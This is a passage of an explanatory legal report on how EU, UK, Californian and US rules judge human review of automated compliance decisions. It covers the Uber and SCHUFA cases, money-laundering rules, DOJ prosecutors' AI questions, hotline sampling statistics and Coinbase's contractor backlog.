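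Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension. It said fraud suspensions were usually brief, it never permanently deactivated anyone suspected of fraud without human review, and it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. The Dutch authority contradicts the last claim for deactivations over low ratings.

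Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. That number covers only one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, and the authority has not published a total. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the GDPR allows up to 4%.

Uber has appealed, and no ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The fine may still be reduced or annulled. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then had been annulled or were being challenged.

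The Dutch authority's fine concerned the immediate block that Uber's software could place on a driver flagged for suspected fraud, before any person had looked at the case. The risk team decided later whether to make the deactivation permanent, and the fine does not show that this later review was a rubber stamp. The Court of Appeal dealt with permanent deactivations. Uber said two people had taken the decision but couldn't show what they had contributed. Uber's claim that people reviewed every permanent fraud deactivation could be true without disproving either finding.

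The remedies differ as well. Uber could fix the automatic block by having someone look at the case before the driver loses access, or by showing that an exception applies and providing the safeguards. For the permanent deactivations, Uber needed evidence that the reviewers' work could change the result. More staff would not have helped, since the process already required two people to agree.

Many compliance tools also act before any human review. Suppose an expenses tool freezes a salesperson's company card on Friday evening and a compliance officer reviews the case on Monday. The freeze was an automated decision, however good her review is. It probably doesn't breach Article 22, because losing a company card for a weekend is hardly a significant effect. If the tool instead stops a freelance courier from taking jobs, the courier starts losing income immediately, and Friday's decision was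 still automated even if someone reviews it on Monday.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

In the Uber case, the same company ran the software and employed the reviewers. But often one company sells a score and another acts on it. The seller can then say that it only provided information, and the customer can say that an employee made the decision, so both can deny having made an automated decision.

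The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to make their payments. In 2018, a person with a negative score asked SCHUFA for more information. SCHUFA explained only the basics of its system and treated the rest as a trade secret. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice in October 2021 whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

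Biber summarises the advice that Advocate General Pikamäe gave the court in March 2023. He concluded that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, because it used personal data to evaluate someone's finances and reliability, and that a refusal of credit clearly affects the applicant. It was harder to identify which step was the decision, because the process ran from the profile to the score and then to the bank's answer. Pikamäe looked at the score's effect on the applicant. If a bad score tends to settle the bank's answer in advance, the bank's own step is purely formal, and the score affects the applicant as soon as it is produced.

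He was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could lose their rights to obtain information about the score and to have it corrected or erased. The Wiesbaden court had added that, in the experience of data protection supervisors, the score played the decisive role in lending.

The Court of Justice took the same view on 7 December 2023. A credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score for someone's ability to pay and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. A bank employee who signs the refusal doesn't change this if she only applies the score.

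The court did not define "draws strongly" with a percentage or a list of tasks, so companies still have to judge how much reliance is too much. Newer rules in the UK, in California and in EU money-laundering law are more specific about what a reviewer must do. In draft guidance in March 2025, the Dutch authority proposed that reviewers must have real power to overrule the algorithm and must use that power when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's summary.

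### Applying the test to a compliance score

Suppose a manufacturer sells through self-employed agents and pays a due-diligence firm to score each agent's corruption risk from 0 to 100. The manufacturer's policy is to review any agent who scores above 80. Last year 50 agents scored above 80, and after review the manufacturer ended its contracts with 49 of them.

If the reviewers did little more than confirm that the score was above 80, the score was in effect the decision. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the due-diligence firm may then be making automated decisions about the agents, even though it has never dismissed anybody. It would need an exception to Article 22 and could owe the agents an explanation. Whether it has these obligations depends largely on how carefully its customer's staff read the files, and the firm can't see that. SCHUFA was about credit scores, so a court would have to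 extend the reasoning, but nothing in it obviously depends on the score being about money.

The 49 terminations alone don't prove strong reliance. The reviewers might have found false invoices in all 49 files, and would then have ended the contracts without any score. The manufacturer could test this by giving some of the same files, without the scores, to reviewers who haven't seen them. If the new reviewers would have kept half of the agents, the original reviewers relied strongly on the score.

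An accurate score is no defence. If staff follow even a perfect score automatically, the score still counts as the decision, because Article 22 concerns who decides as well as whether the result is right. A compliance team that measures only its error rate could therefore miss a breach.

The misconduct score for salespeople is a milder case if the compliance officer uses it only to choose whom to investigate. An investigation may not affect the employee significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. It also produces its own evidence, so by the time of a disciplinary hearing the company might have receipts, emails and the salesperson's explanation. A dismissal based on those would not draw strongly on the score. But if the company puts everyone who scores above 90 on unpaid suspension while it investigates, Article 22 could apply to the suspension, even if the investigation is thorough.

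Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not cover a score for a limited company, although it can cover a score for the company's owner. Like the AI Act's Article 14, it also does little about missed cases.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal was part of a Digital Omnibus on data rules, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. PPC Land reports that the new text would let a company automate a decision even when a person could have made it. If that becomes law, some companies might stop claiming that a reviewer made the decision, admit that the software did, and offer a human review to anyone who asks for one.

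## Three newer rules that say what a reviewer must do: EU money-laundering law, the United Kingdom and California

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define human involvement, so regulators and courts have had to work out what counts. Three newer rules are more specific. EU money-laundering law lists decisions that software may not make alone, the United Kingdom has written a test of human involvement into its data protection law, and California has defined what a reviewer must know, examine and be able to change. A company that carries out a poor review breaks the law under the EU rule. In the UK and California, it can often go ahead with the decision, but it owes the person rights that wouldn't apply after a proper review.

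### Decisions that need a person under EU money-laundering law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) binds banks, crypto firms, some lawyers, dealers in precious metals and other businesses that criminals could use to launder money. It applies from 10 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*.

Article 76(5), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), lets these firms use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions about customers. But it requires "meaningful human intervention" when a firm takes on, refuses or drops a customer, raises or lowers the checks on one, or carries out or refuses an occasional transaction. An occasional transaction is a one-off for someone who has no continuing relationship with the firm, such as a tourist changing cash.

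Unusually, the rule covers lowering the checks on a customer as well as raising them. A person must review even a proposed reduction, which may prevent some of the missed cases that the AI Act and the GDPR do little about. This could be a lot of work. If a bank's model recalculates every customer's risk overnight, it might change the checks on thousands of them, and on a literal reading a person must review each change.

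Article 76(5) says the purpose of meaningful human intervention is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, but it doesn't define the term. An analyst reviewing a refusal would therefore have to check whether the facts behind it are right and whether refusal is a sensible response to them. For example, an applicant may really have a cousin in politics, but the bank could still reasonably open the account and monitor it more closely.

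The regulation's preamble adds the regulation's own safeguards to those in data protection law. For the listed decisions, a bank therefore probably can't avoid the reviewer by getting the customer's consent to full automation, as it might under the GDPR alone. The preamble is slightly confusing because it also states that firms should be able to use automated decision-making as set out in Article 22 of the GDPR, which can be read as permission to leave people out.

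The system may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which covers identifying customers, finding out who owns them and monitoring what they do. Payment history should qualify, but browsing data that the bank's marketing department bought probably wouldn't. AMLA, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, finalised a standard on 1 October 2026 that specifies what firms must collect and verify, according to K&L Gates' *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards On AML/CFT Requirements* (2026). The European Commission still had to adopt it.

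Stricter conditions apply to criminal records. A firm needs procedures that distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. Suppose a news-search tool finds an article about police questioning an applicant as a witness, and the model scores this like a conviction. An analyst can catch the mistake by opening the article, but not from the score alone.

The customer may also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. In the Uber case, the driver whom the company had interviewed lost the right to information about the software because a person had intervened. Article 76(5) requires both human intervention and an explanation, so a careful review doesn't remove the right to an explanation. But because the explanation is of the decision, it might reveal less about the software than the GDPR right does.

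Reports of suspicious activity are an exception, and the bank must keep them secret from the customer. Someone who suspects that a report led the bank to close their account can ask a data protection authority to check whether the bank handled their data lawfully. The authority may tell them the result without revealing whether a report exists.

### Software may still clear the alert

Clearing a payment alert isn't on Article 76(5)'s list. When an analyst clears the café owner's alert, the bank neither takes on a customer nor drops one, and a wire from an account holder isn't an occasional transaction. So the article doesn't prevent software from closing the alert without human review.

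Deciding to report the café owner isn't on the list either. But under Article 69, the compliance officer must submit the report, according to KPMG's *How the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation impacts the internal governance of obliged entities* (2025). The officer must also be able to report directly and independently to the management board.

After an alert, a person must intervene meaningfully if the bank closes the café owner's account or puts him under closer checks. The same applies if software clears the alert and then moves the owner to lighter checks.

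Article 76(5) doesn't mention temporary suspensions, so it is less clear whether it covers them. AMLA's draft guidelines on monitoring customers would let firms suspend transactions while they wait for missing documents. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), a letter from a trade body whose members include PayPal and Revolut, complains that the draft sets no limit on how long this may last. For the customer, a six-month suspension is much like losing the account. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to a suspension.

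The same draft would expressly allow firms to close cases automatically. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* explains that they may do so only if automated analysis has found no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk. This is a weak safeguard, because that analysis may be wrong. Firms would have to test their monitoring regularly, using its past performance and the results of earlier escalations. Those results leave out the cases that the software closed, so a bank would need quality checks on those cases too.

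According to A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships*, AMLA wants effective human oversight of advanced tools "where appropriate", along with suitable staff training. The Electronic Money Association reports that the draft guidelines don't require a firm to understand the model in full technical detail. But a firm that buys its tool must get enough information from the supplier to explain and challenge the results.

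The association asks AMLA to confirm that this doesn't mean access to source code, model parameters or training data. Source code would be little use to an analyst working through a queue of alerts. She may need to know which kinds of customer the training data covered, but a written summary would probably be enough.

Comments on the draft closed on 3 September 2026, and AMLA expected to publish the final version before the end of the year. It does not seem to have done so by early December.

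AMLA must also issue guidelines on compliance staffing, which matter more for whether an analyst has time to read the file. These fall under Article 9(4), on internal policies, procedures and controls, and Mondaq's *AMLA consults on EU AML business risk assessment guidelines* lists them as a separate task. KPMG's *AMLA Single Rulebook 2026* counts 20 sets of guidelines that AMLA must write, most of them due in 2026 or 2027. No final text on staffing appears to have been published yet, so a bank recruiting analysts for July 2027 has to guess how many AMLA will consider enough.

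AMLA published draft guidelines on outsourcing on 26 November 2026. Under them, a firm that outsources transaction monitoring would remain responsible for compliance, as Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026) notes. The consultation runs until 26 February 2027.

### The United Kingdom: involvement in every decision

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles turn the general prohibition on such decisions into a general permission, with safeguards.

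A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act leaves the details to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), says a reviewer should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and have the training and qualifications to do so. She should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The company should keep a record of how she was involved.

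The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every decision about a person. Spot checks can show how well reviewers work, but they can't replace review, because nobody was involved in the cases outside the sample. The review must also happen before the company applies the decision, so a check after an automatic block like Uber's would come too late. The ICO considers that freezing someone's bank account over possible fraud can be a significant decision.

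The draft may exclude some simple compliance software altogether. In the ICO's view, a system isn't making its own decision if it only applies a rule that a person set, such as accepting only certain payment cards. A payment firm that refuses all gambling businesses could probably automate that refusal. The exclusion wouldn't cover a score that weighs an applicant's history, because such a score evaluates the person.

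In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, which seems generous to employers. The ICO doesn't say whether the manager asked why the employee was late, so the review might still count if the manager relied on accurate records and never learned that a rail strike had caused the lateness.

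The audit criteria in the ICO's *Human review* are more demanding. Reviewers should have manageable caseloads and enough time, as well as knowledge, experience and authority. They should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions should reflect the reporting lines. A fraud analyst whose bonus depends on the sales director, for example, would find it hard to reject that director's best customer.

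Under the criteria, companies should also log every override and the reasons for it. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the company deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. It also expects companies to have a way to review cases again if a reviewer turns out to have been making bad decisions. An override log helps with this, but it records only disagreements with the system, so it would have no entries for an analyst who approved everything.

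These are audit expectations, not legal requirements, and they still refer to the old Article 22. Companies may need them, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The guidance is still a draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to finish it in the summer of 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new regulator must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq doesn't expect to take effect before 2027. Courts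 will have to take the code into account where it is relevant.

A company whose review fails the UK test must offer the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), it must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

A company still can't base an automated decision even partly on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, unless it meets extra conditions. It also can't use "recognised legitimate interests", a set of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, as the legal basis for an automated decision. These purposes include preventing crime, so a fraud team that relies on this basis needs a reviewer who really takes part in the decision.

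### California: look beyond the output

California's rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025).

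California's rules define human involvement. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and weigh it with other information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The same reviewer must meet all of these conditions, so a junior analyst who reads the whole file but can't change the result doesn't count, nor does a director who can change it but reads only the score.

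The GDPR guidelines leave open whether studying the score alone is enough. California requires the reviewer to weigh other information too, so an analyst who studies a score for twenty minutes and looks at nothing else would not comply, at least if other relevant information was available.

The rules apply when a business uses the technology for a "significant decision" about a consumer. Clearwater, in *CCPA's New Era*, lists providing or denying financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Advertising doesn't count. In *FSOR Appendix B*, part of its reply to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency confirms that the technology doesn't have to involve AI. Most ethics programmes deal more with hiring and dismissal than with bank accounts, so an employer that dismisses staff based on a misconduct score should check its reviewers against this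 definition.

According to Mayer Brown (2026), businesses already using the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, and those that start later must comply from the day they start. They must notify people before using it, let them opt out (with exceptions), and answer requests for information about its use.

A business with adequate human involvement avoids all these duties, as National Law Review points out. Companies therefore have a reason to do just enough review to qualify, as they did after the Dutch Uber ruling. California's definition doesn't include a duty to keep records, which makes weak reviews harder to detect. Mayer Brown advises companies to list the decisions they make with the technology and how far people are involved in each. Any company that relies on the exception will need a similar record if a regulator asks.

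### How the requirements differ

The UK column combines the Act with the ICO's draft guidance, so everything in it except the right to contest could still change.

| | EU, Article 76(5) | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not specified | Must understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Other evidence consulted | Not specified, but the review must ensure an accurate and appropriate decision | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | Other relevant information as well as the output |
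| Authority | Not specified, though "meaningful" implies it | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Record | Not specified | How the person was involved | Not part of the definition |
| Right to contest | Yes, even after human review, except over reports to the authorities | Yes, if human involvement wasn't meaningful | Opt-out and access to information, with exceptions, if human involvement was inadequate |

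Article 76(5) describes the reviewer most vaguely but gives the customer the most durable rights. The UK and Californian rules describe the reviewer in more detail, but their special protections no longer apply once the reviewer meets that description. None of the three sets a minimum time for a review.

### A refusal confirmed in one minute

Suppose a self-employed florist applies for a bank account. An AI model gives her a money-laundering risk score of 87 out of 100, and the bank refuses anyone above 80 unless an analyst disagrees. The analyst sees the score and a short list of reasons, including large cash takings and a recent change of address. The florist's accounts and shop lease are in another window, which the analyst doesn't open. After one minute the analyst clicks "confirm", and the bank sends the florist a refusal letter.

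In the EU, the bank needed meaningful human intervention because refusing a customer is on the list in Article 76(5). The analyst's review almost certainly fell short, since the analyst didn't check whether the address was right or whether cash takings are normal for a flower shop. The bank can't fix this by offering the florist an explanation, because it owes her one anyway. If the score also used data from outside the due-diligence process, that would be a separate breach, however good the analyst's review was. The refusal may also break Article 22 of the GDPR, and if the bank bought the score from another company, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the seller might have made an automated decision too.

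In the UK, the analyst's authority to disagree wouldn't be enough, because she didn't consider the data behind the score. The refusal was therefore probably a solely automated decision, and losing access to a bank account is likely to count as significant. The bank may still be allowed to automate the refusal, unless the model used sensitive data or the bank relied on the wrong legal basis. Its mistake would be to assume that the analyst's click made the decision human and so omit the safeguards. The bank would have been legally safer if it had used no analyst but given customers a working way to contest refusals.

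The Californian version is more hypothetical, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that banks handle under federal law. If the rules did apply, the analyst's review would fall short because she never opened the window and so didn't weigh the score with the other information in the file, though she may have understood the score perfectly and had full power to reject it. The bank would have needed to notify the florist before using the system, and the florist could have asked how it was used. She might also have had a right to opt out.

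One minute is sometimes enough. If the model had flagged a forged passport and the analyst could see that the country's name was misspelled on it, she could check the application and refuse it properly in that time.

Suppose instead that the analyst opens the accounts, rings the florist about the address and still refuses her for defensible reasons. The bank would probably satisfy all three rules. In the EU, the florist could still demand an explanation and challenge the refusal. In the UK and California, the rules on automated decisions would not apply because of the analyst's careful review, so the florist would have to rely on any other rights the law gives rejected customers.

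## The questions US prosecutors ask about AI in a compliance programme

The European and Californian rules mostly protect people from careless decisions about them. US prosecutors usually look at a company's compliance software after they suspect that somebody there committed a crime, and they want to know why the company's controls didn't stop it.

US prosecutors work from the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which is about twenty pages long and consists mostly of questions. The department's Criminal Division first published it in 2017 and added questions about AI in September 2024.

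### How the answers affect a case

A US company can be criminally liable for crimes its employees commit on its behalf. Prosecutors have broad discretion over whether to charge it, and the quality of its compliance programme is one of the factors they weigh. They assess the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges, so a company that had poor controls in 2023 can still benefit if it has improved them by 2026.

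A good programme can also reduce the fine, which under the federal sentencing guidelines depends partly on whether the company had an effective programme when the misconduct happened. The programme may also spare the company a monitor, an outsider who checks for a set period that the company is keeping to its settlement. In deciding whether a monitor is necessary, prosecutors consider whether the company has tested its improvements to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct.

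Since March 2026, a department-wide policy has made the outcomes more predictable. Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement* (2026) says that a company normally avoids prosecution if it reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right. A company whose report narrowly fails to qualify as voluntary self-disclosure may still get an agreement with no monitor and a fine reduction of 50% to 75%. Faegre Drinker (2026) lists improvements to the compliance programme among the factors that affect the size of the reduction and whether a monitor is needed. The department's new Fraud Division must follow the same policy, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* (2026).

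The Evaluation is guidance to prosecutors, not a law, so nobody can fine a company merely for having no answer to its questions. The department describes the questions as neither a checklist nor a formula. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Deputy Attorney General’s Keynote Address at ACI Conference* (2025) records that Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, used a December 2025 speech to repeat the usual caveat that enforcement policies are internal guidance. A company that never comes under criminal investigation may never have to answer the Evaluation's questions.

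### What the department asks about AI

The AI questions cover both a company's ordinary business and its compliance programme. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, gave the example of criminals using AI to generate false approvals and documents when she announced the questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. Prosecutors also ask whether the AI that a compliance team uses is reliable and who is accountable for it.

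The prosecutors' guidance counts even very simple machine learning as AI, but not software that only follows rules written by people. The AI questions therefore don't cover a tool that flags every gift worth more than $100. Prosecutors can still ask whether the company has tested such a tool, because they ask that about controls in general.

Prosecutors ask how the company monitors and enforces accountability over its use of AI. A chart naming the person responsible for each model is a start, but it doesn't show that the company enforces that responsibility. Minutes of a meeting at which that person suspended a faulty screening model over the sales director's objections would be better evidence. Prosecutors also ask whether the company has refused compliance staff's requests for resources, and whether it spends much more on technology to find business than to detect misconduct. A retailer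 would have difficulty defending its spending if it had 40 data scientists working on prices and nobody maintaining its hotline model.

Prosecutors ask how the company trains its employees to use technologies such as AI, but the Evaluation's general questions on training are more demanding. Prosecutors ask whether the company tested what staff had learned, what it did about those who failed, and whether the training changed how people work. They also ask whether "gatekeepers", such as employees who approve payments, know what misconduct to look for and when to escalate it. A company could answer some of these questions with reviewers' results on planted test alerts, but none of them with an attendance list.

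Prosecutors also ask whether the company monitors and tests its AI to check that it works as intended and follows the code of conduct, and how quickly the company can detect and correct a bad decision. The supplier's test results are weak evidence, because the supplier probably tested the model on other companies' data. The company needs dated test results from its own cases. It also needs a log that shows, for each known error, the dates of the first wrong decision, its discovery and the fix.

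### Two readings of "baseline"

The hardest question to interpret is "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" The department doesn't define "baseline".

"Baseline" could mean a benchmark of how well people do the same job. To set one, a company might take 300 hotline reports that it has fully investigated, 40 of which turned out to be serious. Experienced investigators who don't know the outcomes would sort the reports without seeing the model's marks. If they missed 8 of the 40 serious reports and the model missed 10, the company could decide whether the model's speed justified missing two more.

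The company has to compare how the model and its staff each sort reports with what the investigations found. If it only measures how often the model agrees with staff, a model that has learned to make the same mistakes as them will score very well. The company should also make this comparison before it relies on the model, because a few years later it may have no investigators who are used to sorting reports without it.

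"Baseline" could also mean a minimum level of human involvement. The evidence would then be a written list of decisions the software may not make alone, such as closing a bribery report, with logs showing that a person made them and what they looked at.

The wording favours the benchmark reading, because the company uses the baseline "to assess AI", and the number of people overseeing a model is little indication of how good it is. The neighbouring questions, about keeping AI to its intended purposes and about accountability, fit the oversight reading better. A company can satisfy one reading and fail the other. Its model might outperform experienced investigators in a test and then run unsupervised, or an officer might read every flagged report without anyone having checked whether the model chooses reports better than she would. A company that expects the question should prepare evidence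 of how the model compares with human reviewers and of how people supervise it.

### What has changed since 2024

The Evaluation doesn't seem to have changed since September 2024. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) noted in March that the Evaluation was still in effect, although the current administration pays less attention to corporate misconduct.

On 3 December 2026, Blanche, by then attorney general, supplemented it with a nine-page memorandum on "Super Intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI. The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors are to examine what a company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" isn't enough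 by itself. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the Department of Justice's AI task force, called for real-time monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI agents may do in the department's announcement (Department of Justice, 2026).

The memorandum's main addition concerns records. Prosecutors should ask whether a company's records give a reliable account of what people instructed and decided, and of what the system did, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). Blanche's example is "zero data retention", where the AI supplier doesn't store prompts and outputs. A company may have good privacy reasons for choosing this, especially for hotline reports that name colleagues. But if the company keeps no copy either, it may be unable to show why its model ranked a particular report low.

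Weak controls don't necessarily establish criminal intent under most laws. Robinson mentions a footnote that lists the Bank Secrecy Act among the limited exceptions, so a bank with poor alert review faces more criminal risk than a manufacturer with a poor hotline.

There is no obvious example of a settlement that depended on the AI questions. Blikshteyn and colleagues wanted to persuade companies to take the questions seriously, yet the AI enforcement they cite concerns discrimination in housing, price fixing and misleading claims about AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) notes that the December announcement named no newly charged company. In October 2026, the department made its first "near-miss" agreement under the new policy with Extreme Networks, a network equipment maker whose staff in Russia had hidden a weapons manufacturer's identity from its trade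 compliance team. Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (2026) attributes the credit the company received to cooperation and remediation.

This is only weak evidence that prosecutors ignore the AI questions. The department resolved just 34 corporate criminal matters in 2025, according to figures in Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, and companies usually answer questions about their compliance programmes in private meetings.

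### A hotline where people read only the urgent reports

In a hypothetical example, a company's hotline receives 1,000 reports in a year. A model marks 150 of them urgent, and the compliance team reads only those. The team finds 30 serious reports but misses another 10 among the 850 that nobody opens.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent and read | 30 | 120 | 150 |
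| Not marked and unread | 10 | 840 | 850 |

The Department of Justice asks how companies measure the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of their data analytics models. If a model flags 150 of 1,000 reports as urgent, including 30 of the 40 that are serious, its precision is the share of flagged reports that are serious, which is 30 out of 150, or 20%. Its recall is the share of serious reports that it flagged, which is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its accuracy is the share of all reports that it sorted correctly, which is 870 out of 1,000, or 87%. Accuracy is a poor guide when serious reports are rare, because a model that flagged none of these reports would be useless but still 96% accurate.

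The team can calculate precision from the reports it has read, but not recall, because it doesn't know about the other 10 serious reports. Recall would be 100% if the unread pile contained no serious reports and 23% if it contained 100, but in both cases the team would see the same 150 reports, 30 of them serious. Better training or a second check of every urgent report wouldn't help, because neither would give the team any information about the reports it hasn't opened.

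The team therefore has to read some of the other 850 reports. If it picks a tenth of them at random, or 85, it will on average find one of the 10 serious ones. Finding one in 85 suggests there are about 10 in all 850, although an estimate based on a single find is very rough.

The team could also find none of the 10 serious reports. Each has a 90% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance of missing all 10 is about 35% (0.9 to the power of 10). In about one year in three, the team would read 85 harmless reports and might wrongly conclude that the model misses nothing. A clean sample is still good evidence against a much worse model, because if the pile held 28 serious reports, the team would find none only about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10, the team would have to read about 220 reports.

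The team could improve its odds by reading more of the reports that the model almost marked urgent, much as banks test transactions just below their alert thresholds. But it should still pick some at random from the whole pile, because a model that can't detect a type of misconduct may give it a very low score. It also helps to mix the sampled reports with the urgent ones and hide the model's marks, so that readers don't assume the sampled ones are harmless.

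The value of checking a sample of reports depends on how carefully the reviewer reads them. A report that "the new warehouse roof went to the usual people" could be a complaint about the builders or the first sign of a rigged tender, and the reviewer may have to make a phone call to find out.

For a hotline of this size, sampling may not be necessary. At ten minutes each, the 850 reports would take one person about three and a half weeks a year. The company could use the model to set the order in which people read the reports and still have someone read them all. Sampling makes more sense for a bank with millions of transactions.

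In the Evaluation's hotline questions, prosecutors ask how the company decides which complaints to investigate and whether it tests the hotline, for example by tracking a report from start to finish. The questions don't specifically mention unflagged reports, but the company should track one that the model ranked low, because an urgent report may go through without any problems.

Suppose one of the 10 unread reports warned that a sales manager was bribing a customs officer, and the bribes come to light two years later. Prosecutors will ask whether the company had earlier opportunities to detect the bribery, including complaints, and why it missed them. The department accepts that misconduct doesn't by itself prove that a programme was ineffective. The company could argue that its programme was working, even though it missed this report, if it had sampled its unread reports every year, found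 that the model was weak on bribery and corrected it. If it had only ever checked the urgent reports, it would have to explain why nobody read the warning for two years.

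## Coinbase and U.S. Bank: too many alerts for the people reviewing them

One person could read a year's reports from a small hotline in about a month. A bank or a crypto exchange may get that many alerts in a day. If its analysts can't keep up, it has to hire more analysts, spend less time on each alert or generate fewer alerts. Coinbase hired more than a thousand people in a hurry, while U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts. Both paid large penalties, and the settlement papers describe their alert reviews in unusual detail.

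Neither set of papers mentions AI. Both companies' software relied on rules and thresholds, although one of U.S. Bank's tools also scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer.

### How Coinbase's backlog disappeared

Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency trading platform and must monitor transactions for money laundering, much as a bank does. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of January 2023, compared with January 2020, customer sign-ups were 15 times higher in May 2021 and monthly transactions were 25 times higher in November 2021. Coinbase had too few compliance staff to handle the alerts this growth produced. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old. Coinbase also had 14,000 customers waiting for the closer checks that high-risk customers need.

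Coinbase told the New York regulator that it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022. It hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" them, and in April it reported that it had resolved the backlog.

A backlog is the number of alerts that nobody has closed, so closing an alert badly reduces it just as much as closing it well. The backlog could therefore reach zero whatever the quality of the reviews. A contractor who cleared 50 alerts without opening a customer file would have reduced it more than a colleague who read ten files properly.

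Much of the contractors' work was poor. When they started in January and February 2022, Coinbase couldn't scale up its training for so many people and didn't properly track who attended. The contractor firms were supposed to check their own staff's work, but they didn't always do so to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks.

The main problem may have been that the contractors didn't know what to look for, rather than that they lacked time. Dividing 100,000 alerts among 1,000 contractors gives each of them 100, or two or three per working day over two months. The real workload was probably heavier, since new alerts kept arriving and the contractors may not all have worked at once. But if this estimate is even roughly right, most of them had time to read each file.

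### What the quality checks found

By March 2022, a month before Coinbase told the regulator that the backlog was resolved, its own quality assurance reviews had found serious problems with some contractors' work. In May, it hired an audit firm to examine the work of three contractors, which together had cleared about 73,000 alerts. The contractors were presumably firms, since one had cleared about 41,000.

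The auditors re-examined a sample of alerts and reported in July that more than half failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of 186 sampled alerts of one kind, so Coinbase decided to review all of that contractor's alerts again, about 11,000 in total. In August, it decided to review another contractor's 41,000 alerts again, after that contractor failed on 73% of a sample of one kind. Together, the two sets were about half the size of the original backlog. Coinbase told the regulator about the problems only in July, although it had signed an agreement in February to fix its compliance programme under an independent monitor.

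White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, a law firm's summary, applies the failure rate to all 73,000 alerts, but the order gives it only for the sample. Coinbase also chose these three contractors for the sample because it had doubts about them, so the rate is weak evidence about the others.

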